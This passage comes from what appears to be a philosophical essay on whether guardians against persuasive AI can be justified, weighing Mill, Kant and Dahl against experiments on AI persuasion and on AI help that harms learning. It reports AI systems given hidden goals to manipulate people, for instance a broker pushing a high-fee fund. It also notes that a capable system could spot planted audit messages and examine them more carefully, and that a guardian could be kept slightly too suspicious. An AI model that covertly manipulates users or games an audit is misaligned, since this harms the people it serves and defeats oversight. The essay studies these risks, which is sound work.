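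**Advising.** A second AI system could read the conversation and privately warn her of possible manipulation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested such an adviser, called a warden, with 120 people. Each participant made four decisions after talking to an AI system. In two of them, chosen at random, the system had a hidden goal. In one task, which closely resembles the teacher's problem, participants chose among three simulated funds while a manipulative AI broker pushed a poor one with a high fee. The warden was present in half of the conditions and could send private advice but could not block anything.

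The share of decisions that matched the manipulative system's goal fell from 65.4% without a warden to 30.4% with one. The first figure probably includes people who would have made that choice anyway, but the drop is large. It was 45 percentage points in the fund task but only 19 in a hiring task, where the drop was not statistically significant.

The warden also did some harm when the first system was honest, reducing that system's success in guiding people to the appropriate choice by 8.6 points. In the fund task, the warden sometimes presented an honest broker's interest in the best expected return as possible manipulation.

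Whether such a warden helps overall depends on how often people meet manipulative systems. If *p* is the share of conversations that are with manipulative systems, the warden prevents about 35*p* bad decisions and spoils about 8.6(1 − *p*) good ones per hundred conversations. These are equal when *p* is 8.6/43.6, or about 20%. But losing £60,000 is much worse than choosing a slightly too cautious fund, so a warden could be worth having even if manipulation were rarer than that.

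The experiment also suggests that a guardian may not need to be as capable as the persuader. In simulations with AI models in place of users, the manipulative systems succeeded 34.7% of the time. A warden no more capable than the model it was protecting reduced this to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator reduced it to 10.8%. The Etzionis had expected something similar, and compared an AI guardian to a circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring it protects. Unlike wiring, a manipulator can argue against its guardian, but it had little chance to do so in these simulations because the wardens' advice was private.

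A label would tell the teacher about the commission and let her decide what to do about it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) recommends that decision-support systems show what outcome they advocate, whose objective it serves, and how the user's personal information changed their argument. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in language models.

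Labels may not be enough. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites evidence that disclosure alone may not protect people from personalised persuasion, and warns that users may prefer a system they follow too readily over one that better protects their decisions. Aguirre and colleagues expect companies either to bury notices in terms that nobody reads or to show so many that people dismiss them. Labels can also fail to help the people who need them most. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, reports that calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people without it. A notice about the commission might likewise deter careful savers and do little for the teacher.

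**Delaying.** Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, discusses what he calls choice engines, which recommend options to people using information about them. For retirement savings, a moderately paternalistic engine might automatically enrol workers in a suitable plan and make a costly one harder to choose, for example by showing extra information, requiring several clicks and asking whether they are sure.

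A bank could go further and hold the teacher's payment for a few days. Since October 2024, British banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. American brokers may hold payments from customers who are 65 or over, or who seem unable to protect themselves, if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting the customer. Neither rule would clearly help the teacher if the bond is genuine and the commission lawful.

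A filter would have removed the sales pitch before she saw it. Her savings would still be in the index fund. She might never learn that the filter had blocked anything, and if the bond had been a good one, she would not learn that either.

**Vetoing.** A guardian with a veto could refuse the teacher's transfer outright, as a court-appointed guardian of her property could. Sunstein's highly paternalistic choice engine would have this power over pensions, because it could forbid workers to choose any plan except the one it selected as best for them. Although a veto sounds like the most drastic power, the teacher would know that someone had overruled her. She could demand reasons and still argue for the bond, whereas a silent filter would leave her nothing to contest.

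### Chosen and imposed guardians

If the teacher installed the warden or the filter herself and can switch it off whenever she likes, nobody is using power over her against her will, so her guardian needs no exception to Mill's liberty principle. This is true even if the guardian has a veto. She could tell her bank to refuse any transfer above £10,000 unless her daughter agreed, and as long as she could withdraw that instruction at once, her daughter's authority would depend on her continuing consent. An intelligent adult might want such an arrangement for the same reason a head of state wants bodyguards.

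In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) say that an AI system assists someone when it enables her to better advance the plans and projects that matter to her. They contrast this with unjustified paternalism and domination. A veto might assist a woman who wants above all to be secure in old age and has asked for one, but it would not assist a woman who understands the risk and has decided to gamble on the bond.

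An imposed guardian is different, but how different depends on its power. Advice needs no special justification, since Mill lets anyone reason with an adult who would rather not listen. A compulsory label resembles the warning labels he allows the state to require on poisons. A short hold to make sure she knows about the commission resembles his example of seizing a man who is about to cross a bridge he does not know is unsafe.

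But suppose she now knows about the commission, has waited four days and still wants the bond. The liberty principle forbids anyone to veto the transfer for her own good. To justify a veto within Mill's theory, he would have to show that she is not in the maturity of her faculties. Imposing a filter she has refused needs the same justification if the messages are honest and the only reason to block them is her own good. Someone who wants to intervene could also reject Mill's principle altogether. *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein 2026) describes coercive paternalists who do this because they think findings about human irrationality undermine the principle.

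Sunstein prefers to leave people free to choose because they care about different things. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he argues that choice engines can respect autonomy and still help people overcome their biases. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. Liberals like Mill defended free choice because they thought the chooser knows best, but an engine might be better than she is at identifying what information she lacks and predicting what she will want next year.

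This is a real difficulty for Mill, because an AI guardian, unlike a government, might know a great deal about the teacher. But this knowledge would only give it a better opinion about what she should do. It could offer her that opinion, and she would be free to reject it. Its owners would still need the maturity exception to justify enforcing the opinion, and they would also have to answer objections about who controls the guardian and how often it is wrong.

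### Binding oneself in advance

If the teacher can dismiss her guardian tonight, the persuader may talk her into doing so. She could protect herself by giving up the power to dismiss it quickly. In January, before she has talked to any such system, she tells her bank to hold every transfer above £10,000 for thirty days, and to keep doing so until thirty days after she cancels the instruction. In March she demands that the bank send £60,000 at once, and it refuses, against her present will but on her own earlier instruction.

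Gamblers already make arrangements like this. GAMSTOP, a British scheme, lets people exclude themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and they cannot end the exclusion early.

Mill discusses the extreme case in chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, where he argues that no one should be able to sell himself into slavery, because freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free". He says that we normally leave a man's voluntary choices alone out of respect for his liberty, and because his choice is evidence that what he chose is desirable, or at least endurable, to him. A man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty, and so defeats the purpose of letting him decide.

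Mill sees that this reasoning could apply much more widely, but he limits it because ordinary life continually requires people to accept some restrictions on what they may do later. Still, he thinks people should have some liberty to retract perhaps every agreement except those about money or money's worth. In his *Principles of Political Economy*, he objects to irrevocable commitments because people judge their interests well from experience, but much worse when they decide now what will be best for them at some distant time and leave themselves no chance to change their minds.

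The teacher's thirty-day hold passes this test easily because it covers one type of decision, concerns only money, and lets her get out within a month. If she had instead given an AI system irrevocable, lifelong control over her money, reading and friendships, she would have come close to selling herself into slavery, even if the system served her well. Between these extremes, it matters how broad the power is, how long it lasts and how the person can end it. A five-year ban from gambling sites seems acceptable partly because it leaves so much of life unaffected. It would be much harder to accept a five-year filter on political news, because a voter might need to change her mind during those years and the filter would have removed the information that could have led her to do so.

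Mill's argument against slave contracts can also support protection. Gerald Dworkin read it as allowing paternalism where it preserves a person's freedom to make later choices. If an overwhelming persuader existed, someone who agreed to talk to it might be giving up the later use of her own judgement, much as the slave gives up his liberty. Stopping her could then be justified without calling her immature, since Mill's objection to the slave contract applies to competent adults. The argument would not apply to the systems researchers have tested, which sway some decisions but not others. It would also go further than Mill, who refuses to enforce the contract but does not say the law should stop a man from working for a master he can leave.

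Self-binding still has limits as a defence. The hold helps the teacher only if the persuasion fades or she uses the month to talk to someone else. If the system talks to her every evening, she may be more determined on the thirtieth day than on the first. Self-binding can also benefit the persuader if the persuasion comes first, for example if a company persuades her to bind herself to its own assistant with a long notice period.

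Most people will never make such an arrangement, if only because they don't expect to need one. A legislature could borrow Sunstein's automatic enrolment and put the thirty-day hold on every account, with a right to opt out that takes effect a month later. Nobody could then talk the teacher into removing it in one evening. But she would not have asked for it, and the law would make a man who wanted his money today wait a month, without his consent and for his own good. A defender could say the short delay gives time to check that the choice is really his, as Mill allows at the bridge. That defence no longer works if he explains himself clearly on the first day and the bank still makes him wait.

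## The case against guardianship over adults

A bank that makes a man wait for his money after he has explained why he wants it is using power over an adult for his own good. Mill's maturity exception allows such power only over people whom discussion cannot yet improve, and only if it aims to improve them and succeeds. Someone can therefore accept the exception and still argue that guardians against AI persuasion would fail to meet its conditions.

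### Who decides that people are immature

Mill spent most of his working life at the East India Company, which governed much of India on Britain's behalf and whose power rested on a judgement of this kind. His father got him a post there in May 1823, when he was seventeen. Moir (1990) begins *Mill on India* with Mill's remark that this settled his occupation for the next thirty-five years. He drafted dispatches to the Company's officials, and in 1858, the year before *On Liberty* appeared, he defended the Company's rule in a petition, but Parliament still took away its authority. Vinay Lal complains in *Organic Conservatism, Administrative Realism, and the Imperialist Ethos* that biographers and scholars have been reluctant to ask what the job has to do with Mill's political thought.

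Mill applied the exception to Indians, whom his employer governed. He thought India needed a vigorous despotism and that Indians were not ready to represent their own interests. The political theorist Uday Mehta attacks this view in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999). According to Tunick's *Tolerant Imperialism* (2006), Mehta argues that Mill was too confident of his own knowledge and infantilised Indians without understanding them. In this account, Mill treated their experience as something for enlightened guides to correct and overlooked the way of life they already had.

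Chiu and Taylor report in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* that Mehta also accused Mill of letting "collective histories" decide a person's rights. An Indian could not qualify by proving his own maturity, because Mill judged whole societies. In 1823, the year Mill joined the Company, the Bengali reformer Rammohun Roy and several associates petitioned against a new rule that newspapers in Calcutta needed a government licence. They argued in English, before a British court and then to the king, and lost. They were plainly capable of free discussion, but Mill's test would still have excluded them. Jennifer Pitts adds, in *A Turn to Empire* (2005), that Mill avoided asking whether colonial rule was inherently prone to abuse.

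Tunick himself defends Mill, arguing that by despotism Mill meant government without the consent of the governed, and that Mill still expected it to follow the law and respect people's rights. Mill did not want to turn Indians into Englishmen. In 1836, just after the government in India had decided to spend its education money on English teaching alone, he drafted a dispatch supporting colleges that taught India's classical languages. The president of the Board of Control, which supervised the Company for the British government, cancelled the dispatch. Mill also denied that races differ by nature, and he expected Indians to govern themselves eventually, though not soon.

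Tunick goes further, claiming that Mill never suspended the liberty principle for peoples he thought uncivilised. Tunick relies on a later passage of *On Liberty*, where Mill says he is not aware that any community has a right to force another to be civilised. Chiu and Taylor answer that Mill wrote this about the Mormons, whom he thought open to persuasion. Their reading fits better with the paragraph containing the exception, where Mill calls despotism a legitimate way of governing barbarians.

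If Tunick is right about Mill's character and policies, the precedent is in one way worse for guardianship, because even a humane official who rejected racial theories concluded that Indians should have no voice in their own government for the time being. British rule lasted until 1947, eighty-eight years after *On Liberty*.

Mill wanted definitive proof before anyone governed English workers as children, but he asked for no comparable proof about Indians. Tunick notes that Mill had an unfavourable view of the workers' character and still came to think they should speak for themselves in Parliament, where other members could learn from them.

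The Company's officials also understood their subjects less well than they supposed. In Bengal they wanted to protect farmers by limiting the land tax, but they mistook the zemindars, who collected rent for the sovereign, for landowners and gave them the powers of landlords. The new landlords did nothing to improve their estates. Mill blamed the mistake on "the inability of ordinary minds to imagine" social relations very different from their own. Yet he still thought such officials could judge when Indians would be ready to rule themselves.

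A party should not judge whether adults can cope with AI persuasion on their own if it would gain power or money from finding that they cannot. Such a finding would bring customers to a company that sells protective assistants, and it would give a government control over political argument.

Defenders of guardianship can reply that courts routinely find people incapable without this leading to imperial rule. The judge gains nothing from the finding, and the person has a hearing, a lawyer and a right of appeal. Defenders can add that their case would rest on experiments rather than theories about civilisation, and that the guardianship would cover everyone, including the officials who made the rules.

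These answers work well for a woman with dementia, because the court examines her individually, but they are weaker for a whole population. Experiments on persuasion mostly report averages, which reveal little about whether a particular retired teacher can look after her savings. Counting the officials among those who lack capacity removes the ugliest feature of colonial rule, in which one people judged another. But officials who share the incapacity are no better placed than anyone else to certify it. People can sometimes recognise their own weakness, as a man does when he hands over his car keys before he starts drinking, but he consents to this, so nobody has to certify him as incapable.

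### Whose good the guardian serves

Most parents want their children to grow up, but the German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that guardians of adults often want their wards to stay dependent. In his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* he defines minority as the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance. It is a person's own fault if he lacks courage rather than understanding. He adds that minority is comfortable, because a man with money can let a book understand for him, a pastor be his conscience and a doctor choose his diet.

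Guardians encourage this. Kant compares them to keepers who make their cattle stupid, never let them take a step outside the walking-cart, and then show them how dangerous it is to walk alone. He thinks the danger is not so great, because they would learn to walk after a few falls.

A company that sold protection from persuasive AI would also be tempted to exaggerate the danger. Its customers would learn how dangerous the outside world was mostly from its warnings, and the more warnings they saw, the less likely they would be to cancel. The company could make its assistant slightly too suspicious without lying to anyone, and few customers would notice.

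Kant's diagnosis that people remain under guardians because they lack courage does not fit every victim of an AI persuader. If the system outmatched her, a woman who was deceived has not shown a lack of courage. Kant also assumed that people's mistakes are minor and that they learn from them, but she may lose her pension and never work out how it happened. His suspicion of guardians still applies, since it rests on what they gain from their wards' dependence.

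Mill knew that rulers do not automatically want what is good for their subjects. Chiu and Taylor explain that his remedy for India was to hand government to a separate body of trained officials. He wanted competitive examinations to select them and secure posts to protect them from political pressure. Such a body, he wrote, has "no duty to perform except to the governed". He was referring to the East India Company, and he thought recent reforms had left it very little power to profit from misrule. The Company's earlier record was terrible. Tunick mentions that its rice monopolies helped cause the famine of 1770, which killed a third of the people of Bengal.

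Chiu and Taylor object that an examination selects clever candidates, and that Mill gives no reason to expect clever people to be good. He was less trusting in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), where he calls the relation of superiors to dependants a nursery of vices. If husbands abuse power over wives they often love, officials with no such tie to their subjects are a greater worry. The same objection applies to an AI guardian that a government chooses for its high scores on reasoning tests. The government could learn from those scores that the AI can tell a good investment from a bad one, but not whose interests it would serve.

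The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), considers guardianship democracy's most formidable rival. Its defenders, from Plato onwards, hold that a minority with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. Dahl answers that guardians would have to know what is good for people, want to bring it about, and know how to do so. He doubts that anyone has such knowledge, because political decisions involve choices between competing goods and guesses about risk that science cannot settle.

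Dahl also rejects the comparison of guardians to doctors, since a patient chooses her surgeon and does not let him run her life. He starts by assuming that each adult is the best judge of his or her own good unless someone makes a compelling case to the contrary. He would exclude from the electorate only children, people passing through, and adults proved mentally incompetent.

A defender can rightly reply that a guardian against persuasion needs far less wisdom than Plato's rulers, because it can notice lies, hidden sponsors and fake identities without any opinion about how people should live. This makes a modest guardian much easier to defend, but such a guardian needs only to report what it finds. To overrule a user who has read the report, it has to judge that she is wrong about her own good, and Dahl thinks nobody is qualified to make that judgement for other adults in general.

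The difficulty is greater if there is no lie to report. Suppose an AI system working for an animal charity shows a man accurate pictures of a slaughterhouse, and he gives the charity a tenth of his income. A guardian deciding whether he had given too much would need a view about how much animals matter.

### Who could check the guardian

Other adults can check how parents treat a child. A teacher may notice a bruise, and a judge understands enough about bringing up children to know when something has gone wrong. It is much less clear who could do this for a guardian that protects people from a superhuman persuader. The difficulty can be set out in steps:

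1. A sufficiently strong persuader can make a bad argument look sound to any human being.
2. A guardian who sorts its good arguments from its bad ones must judge them better than any human being can, so the guardian is probably an AI system too.
3. The people it protects cannot tell whether it is sorting correctly, because they would need the ability they lack.
4. If they appoint another system to watch the guardian, they cannot tell whether that system is watching correctly.

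However long the chain of guardians becomes, it must end either in a system that no person can check or in people who are incompetent by the argument's own premises. Kant similarly said of the clergy that if the people's guardians are themselves minors, the result is an absurdity that perpetuates absurdities.

Step 2 is doubtful for present systems, because the wardens Wachowiak and colleagues tested helped even when they were no more capable than the models they protected. The regress is most serious for a guardian that must weigh everything a hypothetical overwhelming persuader might say.

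Step 3 is also too strong, because people can often judge results when they cannot follow the reasoning. A patient who understands nothing about heart surgery can still find out how many of a surgeon's patients died. Customers of an AI guardian could compare their savings with those of people without a guardian. But they could not check that way whether the guardian had improved their views on immigration, because they would first have to agree on which views were better.

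Defenders of guardianship may say that several guardians could compete, and Mill would have had some sympathy with this. Chiu and Taylor quote his claim that an "antagonism of influences" is the only real security for continued progress. His example was ancient Israel, where prophets could challenge both the kings and the priests. If one AI guardian hid something, a rival would have a reason to reveal it. Suppose that three guardians each miss one manipulative message in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one such message in a thousand. But if they share a blind spot, perhaps because their makers trained them on similar material, they may all miss the same one in ten, and three guardians will then protect no better than one.

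Competition among guardians also leaves the ward to decide whom to believe. When two guardians disagree about whether a bond pays a hidden commission, she can ask for the contract. If they disagree about whether her new church is manipulating her, she may have to judge by how convincing each one sounds. The more persuasive guardian would then win, so she would still be exposed to the persuasiveness she needed protection from.

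Audits are more promising. An auditor can send the guardian a thousand messages, including a hundred in which she has planted lies, and count how many lies it catches and how many honest messages it blocks. A person of ordinary ability could run this test on a far cleverer system without having to out-argue it, so audits stop the regress wherever someone knows the right answers in advance. However, a capable system might recognise the planted messages and check them more carefully than others. And on disputed political or religious questions, whoever writes the answer key takes over the guardian's role of deciding what counts as a lie.

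The remaining reply is that people could dismiss a guardian who served them badly. Mill described how Indian princes ruled once Britain had promised to defend them against foreign and internal enemies. They no longer feared rebellion, and they either oppressed their subjects or let the state fall apart. Mill held England morally responsible for half a century of tyranny and anarchy. A law that imposed AI guardians that nobody could remove would take away the same check.

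A right of dismissal may not be enough, however, if the guardian controls what its ward hears. A woman considering dismissing it would have to rely on what it let her read about its mistakes, and if it is a superhuman persuader, it could talk her out of the idea. One remedy is to make the guardian's authority lapse automatically, for example after a year, and let her renew it only after a month without it. The month would expose her to the danger that led her to want a guardian. But she could at least talk to people and systems the guardian had kept from her, and nobody would have to win an argument with the guardian to end its authority.

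Time limits, planted tests and visible results could keep a guardian of savings honest, but they are much less effective at checking one that decides which political or religious arguments adults may hear.

### Whether guardianship improves people and then ends

Chiu and Taylor call Mill's ideal ruler self-extinguishing, because he prepares his subjects to do without him. They draw the details from *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) and *Principles of Political Economy*. The ruler begins by teaching obedience and steady work, then replaces personal commands with general laws, which let people manage much of their own lives. Small farmers who own their land, or pay a fixed rent, learn to plan and save because they keep what they gain. Later the ruler invites representatives to advise him, and in time the people can take over. At each stage he hands over decisions that people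 do not yet make very well, because they learn by making them.

Parents hold a small child's hand at the road, later watch from the kerb, and finally let her cross alone. The road doesn't get harder to cross as she grows, but an AI persuader may improve faster than the adults it talks to.

A defender of guardianship can answer that people need not catch up with the persuaders. An adult could learn which offers to refuse unread, when to wait a day, and whom to call before signing anything, much as a swimmer learns to read the warning flags and stay out of the sea on certain days. Teaching these habits is a sensible aim for a temporary guardian, but the adult would have to learn them through practice, and the guardian would have to allow it.

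Mill's best argument against guardianship over adults is in chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, where he holds that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who lets the world choose his plan of life for him needs no faculty except "the ape-like one of imitation". Someone who chooses for himself has to observe, foresee, judge and stick to his decision. Mill grants that a person might be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way" without doing any of this, but asks what his comparative worth as a human being would then be. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for machines in human form, even if the machines could build houses, fight battles and say prayers. Levine, in *Victorians warn us about AI*, applies the passage to current AI tools and regards such guidance as an urgent threat.

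Mill claims that a guided life is worth less even if it goes well. No experiment could test this, and a person can reasonably answer that she lets an accountant do her taxes so that she can use her judgement on something she cares about. Mill also claims that people lose abilities when something else does the work for them, which researchers have begun to test.

The best-known experiment is by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey took part. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised on set problems and then took an exam without help. The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups for the practice period. The first group had only their notes and textbook. The second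 had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which was given the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints, not answers.

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice and 17% lower on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the textbook group on the exam. GPT Tutor's hints therefore prevented almost all of the harm but produced no measurable gain in what students could do alone.

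The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, adds that GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time, but its errors do not seem to explain the poor exam results. The researchers think students were using it as a crutch. The paper also reports that students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. If adults are equally bad at noticing what a guardian does to their judgement, they will have little reason to dismiss it.

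Adults have shown a similar effect with a newer model. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, some participants worked through twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, which then disappeared without warning. They solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped 20% of those problems, compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

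That comparison was not quite fair. The researchers had dropped people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could pass that test by copying from the AI. In the second experiment, the researchers instead screened people with a test before anyone received help, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% against 89%, and those who had used AI skipped more.

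How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them.

The people who had used AI had probably missed some practice and become less willing to make an effort, since nobody loses the ability to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately afterwards, and say they do not know whether the effect lasts or builds up with daily use. They cite an observational study that raises a similar worry about doctors who use AI in colonoscopies, but observational studies cannot establish the cause.

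Doing fractions is also very different from judging whether someone is telling the truth. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) reports an experiment closer to what a guardian of belief would do. Participants judged news items over several weeks and discussed some of them with an AI system. With its help, their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. By the fourth week, when they judged new items alone straight after using it, their accuracy had fallen by 15.3 points. They got worse mainly at spotting fake items, perhaps because they had learned to trust the AI and become less vigilant themselves. However, their unaided judgement *before* each conversation did not change significantly. That fits a temporary drop in effort better than a lasting loss of skill, but it also means that weeks of accurate help had taught them little.

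Some help does teach. Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2024), in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor*, replaced ordinary homework with GPT-4 sessions in a small randomised trial in four high-school classes, and found larger gains in grammar and more engagement. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026), a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, concludes that AI can help students manage their own learning if it is designed to withhold answers and make them reflect on their methods.

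The more room a guardian gives its ward to practise her judgment, the less it protects her from costly mistakes. A filter judges for her, so it leaves her nothing to practise on, like the chatbot that supplies answers. A guardian that worked like GPT Tutor would ask her who profits from the bond and let her look for the commission herself. She might learn from that, but she might also miss the commission and buy the bond.

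A defender of guardianship could answer this by letting the teacher practise safely, as airlines do for pilots with flight simulators. Every month, a system could try to sell her bad bonds for pretend money, then show her the methods it had used. If she learned to resist, her guardian could let her handle small sums alone and then larger ones, much as Mill's ruler hands over his powers. None of these experiments tested whether such training would work against a strong persuader. But the training would meet Mill's condition better than a permanent filter, and she could take it as a course without having a guardian.

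The other possible defence relies on the need for care instead of improvement. That need can justify a lifelong guardian for a man with advanced dementia, but he would be ill with or without one. A woman who has lived behind a filter for ten years may do badly when it is switched off simply because she has had no practice, and the people who run the filter could then cite her mistakes as proof that she needs it.

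## How far AI out-persuades people, and whether the gap resembles childhood

The dispute over guardianship is partly about values, since many of Mill's followers would object to filtering what adults hear even if the filter worked perfectly. But it also depends on two factual questions: whether AI's persuasive advantage over adults resembles adults' advantage over children, and whether people misled by an AI system can still find out and change their minds.

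### How large the lead is

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting any data.

The first three experiments concerned opinions. Each participant rated her attitude to one of ten positions on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. She then exchanged typed messages with a partner who argued for that position, typically for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told her whether the partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political, to show how much ratings changed without persuasion.

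The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. Some were laypeople, including the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament. Others were world championship debaters, who chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The third experiment used professional canvassers from a British firm, at least half of whom had already held around 10,000 such conversations.

AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than laypeople did, 4.6 points further than champion debaters and 5.9 points further than canvassers. The lead over debaters was 6.0 points when the researchers used only the AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment. AI's full effect averaged 13.9 points over the first two experiments, and no human persuader in those experiments did better.

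A shift of 14 points can turn mild opposition into mild support, for example by moving a woman's rating of a policy from 43 to 57. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. Many of the people who switched had probably started fairly close to the middle.

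Whether AI's lead counts as large depends on the comparison. Champion debaters were about 3.6 points more persuasive than laypeople, and nobody thinks that gap means ordinary adults need guardians. The gap between AI and champions is only slightly bigger. But individual persuaders within each group differed very little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and by that standard AI is well outside the human range.

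The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also get people to act. After a conversation about Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £820,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more. But people part with a £1 survey bonus much more easily than with their savings, and the researchers say that AI's persuasiveness may differ when more is at stake.

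Earlier systems did not out-persuade people as reliably. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Claude 3 Opus needed careful prompting to match human-written arguments in Anthropic's 2024 test. The paper also describes a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants, in which GPT-4, given personal information about the listener, had a 64.4% success rate against human persuaders (odds of about 1.8 to 1).

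### Where the lead comes from

The result from Salvi and colleagues suggests that AI's advantage comes from having information about the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the lead they found mostly to the large amount of information the models provided. In the first three experiments, they told every model to persuade by providing information.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap by giving the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what AI would have said at key moments. They also limited some AI systems to roughly the message length and reply time of a human debater.

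| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached champion debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

Even after coaching, the debaters were 4.1 points behind AI. AI did 4.2 points worse when its messages were restricted to human length and speed, so it only tied with the coached debaters. The tested systems are therefore superhuman persuaders if that only means beating the best people with the same listeners and topics, but not if their messages must also have the same length and speed.

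The number of factual claims seems to explain most of the difference. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted AI made about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and people.

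Hackenburg and colleagues also checked some other explanations for AI's advantage. Schoenegger and colleagues had linked an AI system's lead over paid human persuaders to emphatic words, but in Hackenburg's experiments AI used fewer of them than people did. People who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who had relied on facts.

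The evidence is stronger for the restrictions than for the number of claims, because the researchers randomly assigned only the restrictions. It is reasonable to conclude that the restrictions caused the drop, though it is unclear whether length or speed mattered more. More claims may persuade better because each one adds something, because a listener is more likely to hear the one argument that moves her, or because a long list makes the case look strong.

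These explanations have different implications for Mill. If a woman changes her mind because the nineteenth argument answered her real objection, discussion has improved her as he hoped. But if the number of arguments persuaded her, she has relied on a poor rule of thumb. Participants were also generally bad at noticing which claims were false.

The experiments also slowed human persuaders down by preventing them from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. A canvasser with a file of prepared answers might do better without these restrictions.

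### How long the change lasts

The researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave new ratings five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's remaining effect is also uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3 points), and the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

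The fading weakens the case for permanently protecting people's opinions, because most of AI's effect on them wore off without a guardian. It is less reassuring about decisions that people make only once. If an AI system persuades a retired teacher to transfer £60,000 today, being less convinced by the summer will not help her much. The experiments also do not show what happens when someone talks to the same system every day, which might renew the effect before it fades.

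The participants had volunteered for paid online surveys, and people who would never sign up for such a conversation may react differently. They also dealt with strangers, and only in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's lead over human persuaders may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts, such as a doctor or friend.

The main limitation for the comparison with childhood is that all the participants were adults. The experiments don't measure how far an adult can move a child on the same scale, so we can't use them to compare the sizes of the two gaps. But we can still ask whether the gaps are of the same kind.

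### What children lack

Small children are easy to persuade less because of the speed and volume of persuasion than because they often do not recognise it. The *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children* (Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues, 2004), a research review for the American Psychological Association, found that children under about four or five often cannot tell a commercial from the programme around it and may explain it as another scene. Most children under seven or eight do not recognise that a commercial is meant to persuade them.

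When adults recognise a commercial, they can take four things into account:

1. The advertiser has interests that differ from theirs.
2. The advertiser intends to persuade them.
3. Persuasive messages are biased.
4. A biased message needs a different kind of reading from an unbiased one.

Children come to understand advertising gradually. An eight-year-old may know that a commercial is meant to sell her a toy without expecting it to make the toy look better than it is. Part of the difficulty is seeing things from another person's point of view. Wilcox and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Aloise-Young in which six-year-olds were unable to describe themselves favourably to get picked for a team. A child who cannot yet do this will find it hard to suspect a toy company of presenting its products favourably to sell them.

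Practice does not seem to help children recognise persuasive intent. Those who watch a lot of television are no better at it than others their age. Announcements that a programme will be back after these messages generally don't help small children identify commercials either.

Commercials for children also work differently from the AI systems in the experiments. According to Wilcox and colleagues, these commercials mostly associate a product with fun and happiness and give few facts about it. The AI systems were most persuasive when they gave adults as many factual claims as possible, an approach that would probably lose a five-year-old's attention.

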